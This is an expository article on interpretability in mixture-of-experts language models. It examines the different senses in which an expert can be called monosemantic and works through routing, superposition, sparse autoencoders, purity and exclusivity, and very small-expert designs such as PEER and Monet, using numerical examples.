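# Measuring whether an expert in a mixture-of-experts model is monosemantic

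## Experts, routers and features

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers hold many small networks side by side, called experts, and each input passes through only a few of them. Developers of large language models favour the design because it lets them make a model larger without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it. Such a model can have tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and use a fifth of them or less on any piece of text.

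Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. If each expert handled one concept, they could hope to understand a model by studying its experts one at a time. They call a unit that responds to only one concept monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. Several papers claim that single experts are monosemantic, or nearly so. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the measure, and the measures are hard to judge without knowing how a mixture-of-experts layer works and what a "concept" inside a network might be.

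### The mixture-of-experts layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with N smaller ones and a router.

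The router is usually a single linear map. It takes the token's vector x and produces one score for each expert. A softmax function turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, runs only those, multiplies each output vector E_i(x) by a routing weight g_i(x), and adds the results:

y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x)

For every expert outside the top k the routing weight is zero and the computation never happens, which is where the saving comes from.

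Take one token in a layer of four experts with k = 2, and let the vectors have only two entries.

| Expert | Router score | After softmax | Output E_i(x) | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.237 | (3, 4) | (0.711, 0.948) |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.032 | does not run | none |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.644 | (1, 0) | (0.644, 0) |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.087 | does not run | none |

Experts 3 and 1 have the highest scores, so the layer's output is y = (1.355, 0.948). The two routing weights sum to 0.881 rather than 1 because the softmax ran over all four experts before the selection. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that works this way. In the models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the softmax runs over only the selected experts, which would give weights of 0.731 and 0.269 here. A routing weight of 0.3 therefore means somewhat different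 things in different models.

The expert impact is an expert's routing weight multiplied by the length of its output. Expert 3 has the largest routing weight, but expert 1 has a larger effect on the token. Expert 1's output has length 5, so its impact is 0.237 × 5, or about 1.18, compared with 0.644 for expert 3. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) uses expert impact rather than routing weight alone to find text on which an expert is active, because a selected expert may still output a vector close to zero.

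An expert is also much bigger than a neuron. It converts the token's vector into a list of intermediate values, which are its neurons, and then a linear map turns those values into the output. Each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons. Claiming that the neurons inside experts are clean is therefore different from claiming that the experts themselves are clean.

Studies of this question repeatedly use three open models, OLMoE-1B-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the architecture of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Qwen's page for a later release of the same model gives its parameter counts.

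| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Layers | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 (12.5%) | 16 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 (12.5%) | 24 | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 (6.25%) | 48 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |

OLMoE has 1,024 experts, few enough for a person to read a description of each. But a layer's effect on a token depends on the whole selection of experts, and there are 4,426,165,368 ways to pick 8 experts out of 64. Neither OLMoE nor Qwen3 has a shared expert, which would process every token regardless of the router's scores.

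### Load balancing

Without some correction, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, and an expert that receives no tokens learns nothing. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model with a correction and one without. In the first layer of the uncorrected model, a single expert initially received every token. A second expert later received a share, but the others stayed almost unused, "dead weights" that only took up memory.

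The usual remedy is an extra penalty during training:

L = N · Σ f_i · P_i

Here f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the share of routing probability that the router assigns to it. In a layer of four experts that sends each token to one of them, even use gives a penalty of 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1, the penalty is 4. OLMoE's developers multiply the penalty by 0.01 and add it to the ordinary training loss.

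The penalty pushes towards equal use of all experts regardless of the text's meaning, even though some subjects are more common in text than others. This could affect whether experts specialise. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the balanced model performed better, but they still worried that the penalty might keep experts from specialising in particular kinds of data. They suggest this as a possible reason why earlier studies found little specialisation.

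The penalty's effect on specialisation depends on how much text it covers at once. A document tends to stay on one subject, so if the penalty requires balance within each document, or within a small batch of documents, the router has to spread that subject across all the experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives this as one reason to expect unrelated material in the same expert. Some developers now compute the balance over the whole training batch instead. The Qwen Team did so for Qwen3 to encourage specialisation, and the *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) gives a similar rationale.

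### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a passage being in Korean or a bracket still being open. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to give, and they use several. Researchers commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the values a layer computes for a token). An activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

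Some features have a neuron to themselves, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, with directions 120 degrees apart, so that A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, with negative results set to zero. When A occurs alone, the vector is (1, 0), and the readings are correctly 1 for A and 0 for the others. When A and B occur together, the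 vector is (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5 instead of 1, an error called interference. This works as long as the features seldom occur together, but neither neuron has a simple meaning: the value of the first goes up with A and down with both B and C. Thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions that are almost at right angles, and the interference between any two is much smaller.

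Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They had small networks compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover the features. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it also stored additional ones in overlapping directions. They said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

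Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, the two-neuron space could hold only two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes but are at right angles to each other, so the features do not interfere, yet the first neuron responds equally to both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about rotated features and adds that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotation. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) calls experts "more monosemantic" when they show less superposition, so its results are about overlap between feature directions and do not show whether any unit responds to only one feature.

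Bricken and colleagues give a further cause of polysemanticity, the one that bears most directly on experts. They consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly for A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

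Routing imposes a similar sparsity on experts. An expert is also a whole network that can give different outputs for A and B, so it loses even less than a neuron does by handling both. Sparse routing alone therefore does not guarantee that an expert has a single meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that overlap, one can try to recover them from the activations. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use, it works in two steps:

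z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder (the first line) turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z and sets all but the largest few entries to zero. This list is the sparse code, and each entry is a latent. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The decoder (the second line) rebuilds the vector by multiplying each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adding the results. The b terms are constant offsets. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Bricken and colleagues penalized the latents' total activation instead of fixing a limit on how many could be active.

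SAE dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Lasy and colleagues used 32,768 latents for OLMoE, with 32 active on each token.

A latent is an estimate of a feature, and sometimes a poor one. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, suppose the SAE can use only one latent at a time. If it has latents only for A, B and C, it reconstructs the vector for "A and B together", (0.5, 0.87), as (0.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75. A fourth latent pointing along (0.5, 0.87) removes this error. If A and B occur together often enough, training will favor the fourth latent, even though the example was built with only three features. The reconstruction error cannot reveal the mistake because it is lower with the spurious latent than without it.

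Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check results against. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that methods of this type can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding them does not confirm the superposition theory that motivated the search. The reconstruction is also imperfect. The OLMoE autoencoders of Lasy and colleagues left 0.7% to 21.8% of the variance unexplained. They call their latents a "proxy" for the categories they want to study, which seems accurate.

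### Why experts looked like readable units

The hope that routing would make networks easier to understand dates back to work from 1991, according to Lasy and colleagues. One reason for it is that the router sorts the tokens, so each expert processes only a selection of the text. Routing might also reduce superposition. If features overlap because a layer has too few dimensions, dividing them among experts, only a few of which run at once, might reduce the overlap. Finally, experts are already part of the model, whereas SAEs require a lot of computation for every layer and leave tens of thousands of latents to interpret.

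In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts per layer, looked for a link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it, and found no obvious pattern. Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether experts are coherent. Herbst and colleagues find whole experts coherent enough to describe with a short written label, though they do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. Lasy and colleagues find that the tokens sent to each expert come from many unrelated micro-domains, which are narrow categories such as anatomy within medical text.

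## What it can mean for an expert to have one meaning

Researchers who disagree about whether experts are monosemantic may be measuring different things. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert by the text on which it has the greatest impact, while Lasy and colleagues look at which tokens the router sends to it. Others examine the neurons inside an expert, its weights, or what it adds to the residual stream. Researchers use "monosemantic" in all of these senses, and an expert can be monosemantic in one sense but not another.

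### Five senses of "monosemantic"

| Sense | What has to be true of the expert |
|---|---|
| Routing | The router sends it tokens of only one concept |
| Impact | The tokens on which it has a large impact all belong to one concept |
| Output | It always writes the same kind of information into the residual stream |
| Neurons | Each neuron inside it responds to one concept |
| Weights | Its weights give each feature a direction that does not overlap with the others |

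An expert can have one meaning by impact but not by routing if it writes almost nothing for many of the tokens it receives. Suppose the router sends an expert 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are LaTeX and 900 are a mixture of everything else. The expert's impact is 3 on each LaTeX token and 0.05 on each of the others. LaTeX then makes up 10% of the tokens the expert receives but 87% of its total impact (300 out of 345), and anyone who reads only the tokens with the highest impact will see only LaTeX. The reverse cannot happen, because if every token sent to an expert is LaTeX, the tokens with high impact are LaTeX too. Evidence of clean routing is therefore also evidence of clean impact, but the converse holds only weakly.

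An expert can also have one meaning in what it writes but several in what it receives, or the reverse. Herbst and colleagues measure inputs and outputs separately, as "routing specialisation" and "functional specialisation". An expert that closes brackets might receive tokens from chemistry papers, contracts and computer programs, and do nothing except make a closing bracket more likely to come next. Another expert might receive only the token "<=", but write information about search algorithms when the token is in a program, about inequalities when it is in a proof, and about dosage limits when it is in a medical table.

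Context matters this much in real models. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and calculated each expert's contribution to each latent. One latent is active only on the "<=" in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. A list of the tokens sent to an expert would show the "<=" but not that it came from a binary search.

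An expert can respond to many unrelated concepts even if each of its neurons responds to only one. For example, an expert's 1,000 neurons could form forty groups of 25, each responding to a different, unrelated concept. Herbst and colleagues find, using k-sparse probing (which tests how well a few neurons can predict a concept), that neurons inside experts are closer to monosemantic than those in dense networks. They also argue that the experts themselves should be coherent, but that doesn't follow from the neuron result alone.

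Herbst and colleagues also hold, citing earlier work, that the router sends each expert only a "semantically or syntactically related subset of tokens", which would exclude this case. Their argument depends almost entirely on this second premise, because it would make an expert coherent in the routing sense even if its neurons were not clean, and clean neurons would not make up for the premise being false. Lasy and colleagues dispute this premise.

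### Purity and exclusivity

"This is the Java expert" could mean that the expert handles only Java, or that no other expert handles Java. The first claim is about the expert's purity, and the second is about the concept's exclusivity. In the table below, six experts share 100 tokens from each of six subjects. Here, an expert's purity is the share of its tokens that come from its most common subject, and a subject's exclusivity is the largest share of its tokens that goes to any one expert.

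| | Java | Recipes | Law | Chess | Weather | Algebra | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Expert 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Expert 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Expert 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Exclusivity | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | |

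We can't infer an expert's purity from its exclusivity, or vice versa, because all four combinations occur. Expert 1 is pure and is the only expert for Java, so it is both. Experts 2 and 3 are pure but not exclusive, because they share the recipes. Expert 4 is the only expert for both law and chess, which makes it exclusive but not pure. Experts 5 and 6 are neither.

The table assumes that each token goes to one expert. In OLMoE and Qwen3 each token goes to eight, so no concept can be exclusive to one expert in the routing sense. A concept could still be exclusive in the output sense, if all the output relevant to it came from one of the eight.

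Zhuo and colleagues report that in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 62.1% of the latents have exactly one expert that "dominates" them. This need not mean strong exclusivity, because the threshold for dominating a latent is an average contribution of one fifth. Other experts could together contribute almost four fifths, as long as none of them reached one fifth. Even perfect exclusivity would not make the experts pure, because each one dominates 9,170 latents on average in that layer.

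The distinction is older than the study of experts in language models. Researchers who train networks to represent images often want each dimension of the representation to match a separate factor, such as an object's size or colour. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) calls a representation "modular" if each dimension carries information about at most one factor, and "compact" if only one or a few dimensions carry each factor. Eastwood and Williams had independently called these properties "disentanglement" and "completeness", according to the *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022). *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), on how to evaluate such representations, describes encoders in which several dimensions copy the same factor, and others in which one dimension mixes several factors.

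Ridgeway and Mozer argue against requiring compactness, using the example of an object's orientation. Storing it as one number, the angle, makes 359° and 1° look far apart although they are almost the same. Storing the sine and cosine takes two dimensions but keeps them close together. Similarly, if three experts handled only recipes, a person could still understand each of them, so a claim that experts are monosemantic requires purity but not exclusivity. Exclusivity matters more for removing a concept from a model by deleting an expert.

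Some measures combine the two. Oldfield and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, study experts in image classifiers by deleting them one at a time. For each class of image they record d, the fraction of the model's accuracy that disappears. Their ideal monosemantic expert is one whose deletion destroys all accuracy on one class and changes nothing else, and they score each expert by its distance from that ideal:

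p = ‖d − (1, 0, 0, …)‖

The 1 is in the position of the class that loses the most accuracy, and a lower score is better. Suppose that deleting one expert removes only 30% of the accuracy on alligators, because other experts also recognise them, and doesn't affect other classes. Its score is 0.7. Deleting a second expert removes all the accuracy on alligators and half the accuracy on limousines, so its score is 0.5. The second expert gets the better score even though it serves two classes, because the measure penalises the first for overlapping with other experts.

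### How fine a concept is

Zhuo and colleagues call expert 50 in layer 30 a Java expert. They sampled latents from its dominant set, which is the set of latents whose activation it mainly drives, and had a language model, GPT-5.5, write a short explanation of each. GPT-5.5 judged that 86.7% of the explanations were about Java development, compared with 1.9% for latents from the other experts.

Whether this expert has one meaning depends on what counts as one concept. Its latents include "Java import statements", "JDBC generated keys" (about databases) and "ButterKnife Android imports" (about a library for building phone apps). If Java is one concept, the expert is fairly pure. If import statements are one concept, the expert mixes them with other concepts. If code is one concept, the expert is at least as pure as it is for Java, but it is no longer the only expert for that concept, since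 expert 57 in the same layer specialises in code for web pages.

One way to put a number on this is the effective number of themes. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of an expert's activity that go to each theme, the number is

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The negated sum is the entropy of the shares. An expert with a single theme scores 1, and one that divides its activity equally among forty themes scores 40. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4, while shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give about 2.0, close to the score of 2 for an even split.

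Suppose 30% of an expert's activity is on Java import statements, 30% on Java database calls, 30% on web page style rules and 10% on recipes.

| Grain | Shares | Effective number of themes |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Code, cookery | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Java, web pages, cookery | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Java imports, Java database calls, web page styles, recipes | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.7 |

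The expert is the same in every row. Merging two themes can never raise the effective number, so a coarser grain always makes an expert look at least as pure. Every expert trivially has one meaning at the coarsest grain, but not all experts can at a fine enough grain, because there are then more themes than experts. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, use autoencoders with 1,048,576 latents for layers of 128 experts, or 8,192 latents per expert. Lasy and colleagues make the same argument about micro-domains, which far outnumber experts, so some must share an expert. A verdict on whether an expert has one meaning is informative only if it states the grain, preferably one chosen before seeing the results.

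A headline share does not determine the effective number of themes either. Expert 50 would have 1.5 effective themes if the remaining 13.3% of its latents all belonged to one other theme, and 2.2 if they were spread evenly over twenty others.

The number of concepts on the researcher's list can also affect an expert's score. To score a unit's modularity, Ridgeway and Mozer add up the squared amounts of information it carries about every factor except its main one. They divide this sum by the square of the amount it carries about the main factor and by the number of other factors on the list, then subtract the result from 1. An expert that is equally informative about two concepts scores 0 if those two are the whole list, but 0.99 if the list has 98 further concepts about which the expert carries no information. Its effective number of themes is 2.0 in both cases.

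Herbst and colleagues try to use the data to decide how narrowly to define an expert's meaning. They sort the model's vocabulary into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and compare the tokens that each expert promotes with the average for its layer. The score is 0 if the expert matches the average and approaches 1 as the expert concentrates on tokens that the rest of the layer does not promote. In the late layers of OLMoE, scores are well above those with 10 clusters when 5,000 are used. They conclude that experts in those layers perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects.

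That conclusion seems too strong. Splitting clusters into smaller ones can raise this kind of score but cannot lower it, so some increase is likely for almost any expert. The comparison with an expert that draws tokens at random corrects for small samples, but not for this effect. An expert with several unrelated tasks would also show the same pattern. Suppose a layer divides its output equally among Java, web code, geometry and algebra, and one expert promotes Java and geometry tokens in equal parts. With two clusters, code and mathematics, the expert matches the layer's average and scores 0. With four clusters, it scores 0.31. The increase shows that the expert is selective among the smaller clusters, but not that it has one narrow task.

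### A genus or a disjunction

The effective number of themes does not reflect how the themes are related. An expert that handles round, square and curly brackets in equal parts has 3.0 effective themes, while one that divides its activity equally between C preprocessor directives (instructions such as "#include") and the names of herbs and spices has 2.0. Yet the bracket expert has the better claim to a single meaning, because its themes form a genus: they are all kinds of one thing. Directives and spices have nothing obvious in common, so together they form only a disjunction. Lasy and colleagues report a real expert with this pair of themes.

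In practice, the difference affects what someone can predict from a description. Someone who knows that an expert handles three kinds of bracket can reasonably guess that it will handle angle brackets too, but knowing about the directives and the spices doesn't help anyone guess a third theme.

A broad enough label can cover any disjunction. "Specialised vocabulary" covers directives and spices, but it also covers chess openings and drug names, which the expert may not respond to. A label that fits every known example is therefore weak evidence that the expert has one meaning. A better test is whether the expert also responds to new examples that fit the label.

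If a model has more concepts than experts, some experts must cover several concepts, but they need not be disjunctions of unrelated concepts, since each expert could cover a related group. Researchers have found both arrangements. Expert 93 in the layer that Zhuo and colleagues examined covers geography and weather, which many people would accept as one subject. GPT-5.5 labelled expert 72 in the same layer "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". Oldfield and colleagues show an expert in a 32-expert image model that processed pictures of alligators, limousines and a quilt.

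An expert that seems to handle several unrelated subjects may still have one meaning in the output sense. For example, an expert might close whatever is still open, such as a bracket in a formula, a quotation in a novel or a tag on a web page. Its inputs look unrelated when sorted by subject, but it performs the same operation on all of them. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by content or by the processing the tokens need. Until someone settles this, a list of unrelated subjects shows that an expert is mixed in the routing sense, but not whether it is mixed in the output sense.

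### Clean weights in a toy model

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson study the weights sense in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* by adding a router and several experts to the small networks of Elhage and colleagues. The input is a list of n artificial features. Independently of the others, each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. In the experiments on specialisation, the router sends the list to one expert, which compresses it to m numbers, where m is less than n, and then uses them to approximate the original list.

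The weights of an expert assign each feature i a direction W_i in its m-dimensional space. Chaudhari and colleagues define the feature's dimensionality in that expert as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. If no other feature's direction overlaps with W_i, the sum equals ‖W_i‖² and D_i is 1. In the paper's terminology, the expert then represents the feature monosemantically. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, each has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. In the example after that one, the two rotated features each have a dimensionality of 1, so an expert can be monosemantic in the weights sense but not in the neurons sense.

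Models that divided a fixed number of parameters among more experts stored fewer features per dimension, which means less superposition. But they reconstructed their input less accurately than a dense network of the same total size at every level of sparsity tested.

To study specialisation, Chaudhari and colleagues trained models with 100 features and 10 experts of 10 dimensions each. They initialised the router either with random weights or with a set of features assigned to each expert. They trained 100 models of each type, for a total of 1,000 experts per type, and counted the features each expert represented monosemantically.

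| Monosemantic features in the expert | Experts, random start | Experts, assigned start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

These counts are low for experts with ten dimensions. Experts with a random start average 0.7 clean features, and nearly half have none. Those with an assigned start average 1.0. Chaudhari and colleagues do not state how little overlap a feature needs in order to count, so the exact figures are hard to interpret. They claim that mixture-of-experts models are "more monosemantic" than dense networks, which could be true even if most features remain in superposition.

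They call an expert specialised if it represents certain features relatively cleanly and the router sends it the inputs in which those features occur alone. The two conditions tend to occur together. After a random start, experts with one clean feature received 9.6% of all inputs, 17.9% of inputs containing that feature, and 67.2% of inputs containing only that feature. After an assigned start, the last figure was 100%.

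The association is real, but the experts are far from pure. An increase from 9.6% to 17.9% means that the feature is about 1.9 times as common among the expert's inputs as among all inputs. If the feature occurred in 10% of all inputs, it would occur in only about 19% of the expert's inputs.

The definition also differs from purity because Chaudhari and colleagues regard experts with more clean features as more specialised. The features in their data are independent, so an expert with five clean features represents five unrelated concepts. In a smaller experiment, they randomly assigned five features to each expert, and each expert learned to represent cleanly only the most important of its five. When all features were equally important, the experts stored all of them in superposition. The experts in these experiments could not have collected related features, because no features were related.

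Lasy and colleagues make the general objection that clean weights do not imply single-concept routing. For example, suppose one neuron in a two-dimensional expert responds only to preprocessor directives and the other only to spices. Both features have a dimensionality of 1 and both neurons are clean, but the router sends the expert two unrelated kinds of text. A theoretical construction by Chaudhari and colleagues has the same property. They show that a mixture-of-experts model could avoid superposition entirely by having a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With four features, of which at most two are present at a time, this takes six experts, one for each pair, so each expert serves two concepts.

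Lasy and colleagues add that training may favour such mixtures. Directives and spices seldom occur together, so an expert can take on both with little interference, whereas two features that often appear in the same sentence would interfere with each other. But related features may need similar processing, and so could share an expert's weights. The toy models cannot show which pressure is stronger, because their features are independent and their only task is to copy the input. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a feature belonging to one expert's share of the input space may not hold when the router selects more than one expert, as the routers of OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B all do.

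## Very small experts and the claim of one meaning by construction

In OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a layer has between 32 and 128 experts, each with hundreds or thousands of neurons. Other researchers have built models with far smaller and far more numerous experts, and some of them expect each expert to have a single meaning. Their argument has three steps:

1. A layer handles more concepts than it has experts, so some experts must serve several concepts.
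2. With enough experts, none would have to.
3. An expert so small that it reads one direction and writes one direction can hold only one concept.

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) argues that experts in conventional models mix meanings because there are too few of them. Its own models have 262,144 experts per layer. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) makes the claim about single directions and calls its experts "monosemantic by construction".

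### PEER: a million single neurons

Both projects came after PEER, a layer that He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, designed to make models more efficient. He makes no claim about interpretability. Each PEER expert has one neuron:

e_i(x) = σ(u_i · x) v_i

The expert takes the dot product of the vector u_i and the token's vector x, which gives one number. The function σ leaves large positive numbers roughly unchanged and turns negative ones into zero or nearly zero. The expert then outputs the vector v_i multiplied by the result. An expert of this form is called rank-one. The layer has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 of them and uses 128 per token, because eight separate routers, called heads, each select 16.

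Comparing every token with a million experts would be slow, so "Mixture of A Million Experts" uses product keys. The layer stores two lists of 1,024 half-keys, and each expert corresponds to a pair of half-keys, one from each list. A head computes a query vector from the token, splits it in half, and finds the 16 best matches for each half in its own list. An expert's score is the sum of its two matches, so the 16 best experts must be among the 256 pairs that these half-keys form. The head makes 2,048 half-length comparisons instead of more than a million full-length ones.

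PEER experts share half-keys, but each has its own u and v, which takes a lot of memory. Park and colleagues calculate that a million such experts would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model whose token vectors have 2,048 entries.

### Monet: experts made of shared halves

Monet saves memory by storing only half-experts. In the "horizontal" version, each layer has 512 bottom halves, which read the token's vector, and 512 top halves, which write the output. Any bottom half i and any top half j together make an expert:

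E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

U_i and V_j are matrices, and b_i and c_j are constant offsets. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs. Each expert shares its bottom half with 511 others and its top half with another 511. A "vertical" version cuts the experts lengthwise, so each half supplies half of the neurons and half of the output's entries, but the sharing pattern is the same.

The router scores bottom and top halves separately, and an expert's routing weight is the product of its two half-weights. Suppose that a head selects bottom halves 3 and 5 and top halves 7 and 9:

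| | Top half 7 (0.6) | Top half 9 (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half 3 (0.7) | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Bottom half 5 (0.3) | 0.18 | 0.12 |

This head cannot use experts (3, 7) and (5, 9) without also using (3, 9) and (5, 7). Monet has several heads partly to avoid this limit, since one head can select (3, 7) while another selects (5, 9). PEER has a milder form of this limit. Because its scores are sums, a head that selects two experts with no half-key in common also selects at least one of the two crossed pairs, unless there are ties.

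It is hard to see a Monet expert as a separate unit. In the horizontal version, experts (3, 7) and (3, 9) compute exactly the same neuron values and differ only in what they write and when the router selects them. Anyone who edits bottom half 3 changes 512 experts. To remove expert (3, 7) alone, one has to set its routing weight to zero and leave both halves in place. The layer does not even compute the experts one at a time, because for a single head the sum over all pairs factorises into

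(Σ_j g²_j V_j) (Σ_i g¹_i σ(U_i x + b_i)) + Σ_j g²_j c_j

where g¹ and g² are the weights of the bottom and top halves. This is one blended bottom half followed by one blended top half.

A pair can be specific even when its halves are not, just as a row and a column together identify one seat in a theatre. This may be how Monet comes to have separate experts for "Bay" in place names and "Bay" in "Bayesian", two of the examples Park and colleagues give. But the figure of 262,144 experts counts pairs, and only 1,024 halves in the layer have their own weights. If every combination counted as an expert, OLMoE would have more than four billion in each layer, one for each possible set of eight. The halves of a Monet pair do interact more closely, because the top half transforms the bottom half's values, whereas OLMoE only adds its experts' outputs. Even so, the large number is weaker support for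 "one concept, one expert" than it looks.

Monet's experts are also not rank-one. Each expert in the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 16 neurons, so the argument about single directions does not apply to them.

### How many experts would be enough

Nobody knows how many concepts a layer handles, so we can't tell whether a million experts are enough. The autoencoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3 have as many latents as PEER has experts, but they chose that number rather than counting anything in the model.

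The number of experts needed also depends on how many each token uses. If each token uses only one, the construction by Chaudhari and colleagues, which has a separate expert for every combination of features, would need about 17 trillion experts for 100 features with ten active at a time. If a token can use several experts, one per feature is enough, provided the router can select every possible combination of experts. Monet's heads cannot do this and, strictly speaking, neither can PEER's.

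Having enough experts allows a model to keep concepts apart but does not force it to. Chaudhari and colleagues give a reason to expect that it would, taken from Elhage and colleagues. In a dense network, every neuron uses computation on every token, so a neuron used only for a rare feature is wasteful. If a model computes only the neurons it needs, sharing neurons between features saves much less computation. The toy models that Chaudhari and colleagues trained fit this argument. With 20 dimensions in total and 100 equally important features, superposition was lowest with 20 experts of one dimension each, the closest toy equivalent of a rank-one expert. But these models reduced superposition by learning fewer features, roughly one per dimension, and a language model that dropped four fifths of its concepts in this way would be of little use.

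Ternovtsii and Bilak's models show another way extra experts can fail to separate concepts. The models have 76 to 84 million parameters, with 1,024 rank-one experts in each of eight layers, and were trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Automatically clustering the experts by the words they promote put 36 of them in a single cluster for the integers 1 to 9 and produced four more clusters for other kinds of number, but 73.5% of the experts fitted into no cluster. The model seems to use many experts for one common subject while others remain mixed.

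Load balancing probably contributes to this, since it pushes the router to split a common concept among several experts and put rare ones together in the same expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak weight the balancing penalty at 0.05, five times its weight in OLMoE. Park and colleagues also penalise unequal use, and add a second penalty that pushes the router to put most of each token's weight on one half-expert of each kind. The second penalty reduces the number of experts per token but doesn't limit how many kinds of token an expert receives.

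### One direction can carry several concepts

If a token's vector is a sum of feature directions f_k with strengths a_k, the number that a rank-one expert reads is

u · x = Σ a_k (u · f_k)

Every feature not at right angles to u contributes to the expert's response. If u · f is 0.8 for chess openings and 0.6 for tax law, the expert responds to both and writes the same thing in either case. A vector with 1,024 entries can be at right angles to at most 1,023 independent directions. If a model stores far more features than that, u will generally overlap with many of them, although most overlaps may be too small to matter. The vector v can also blend several features.

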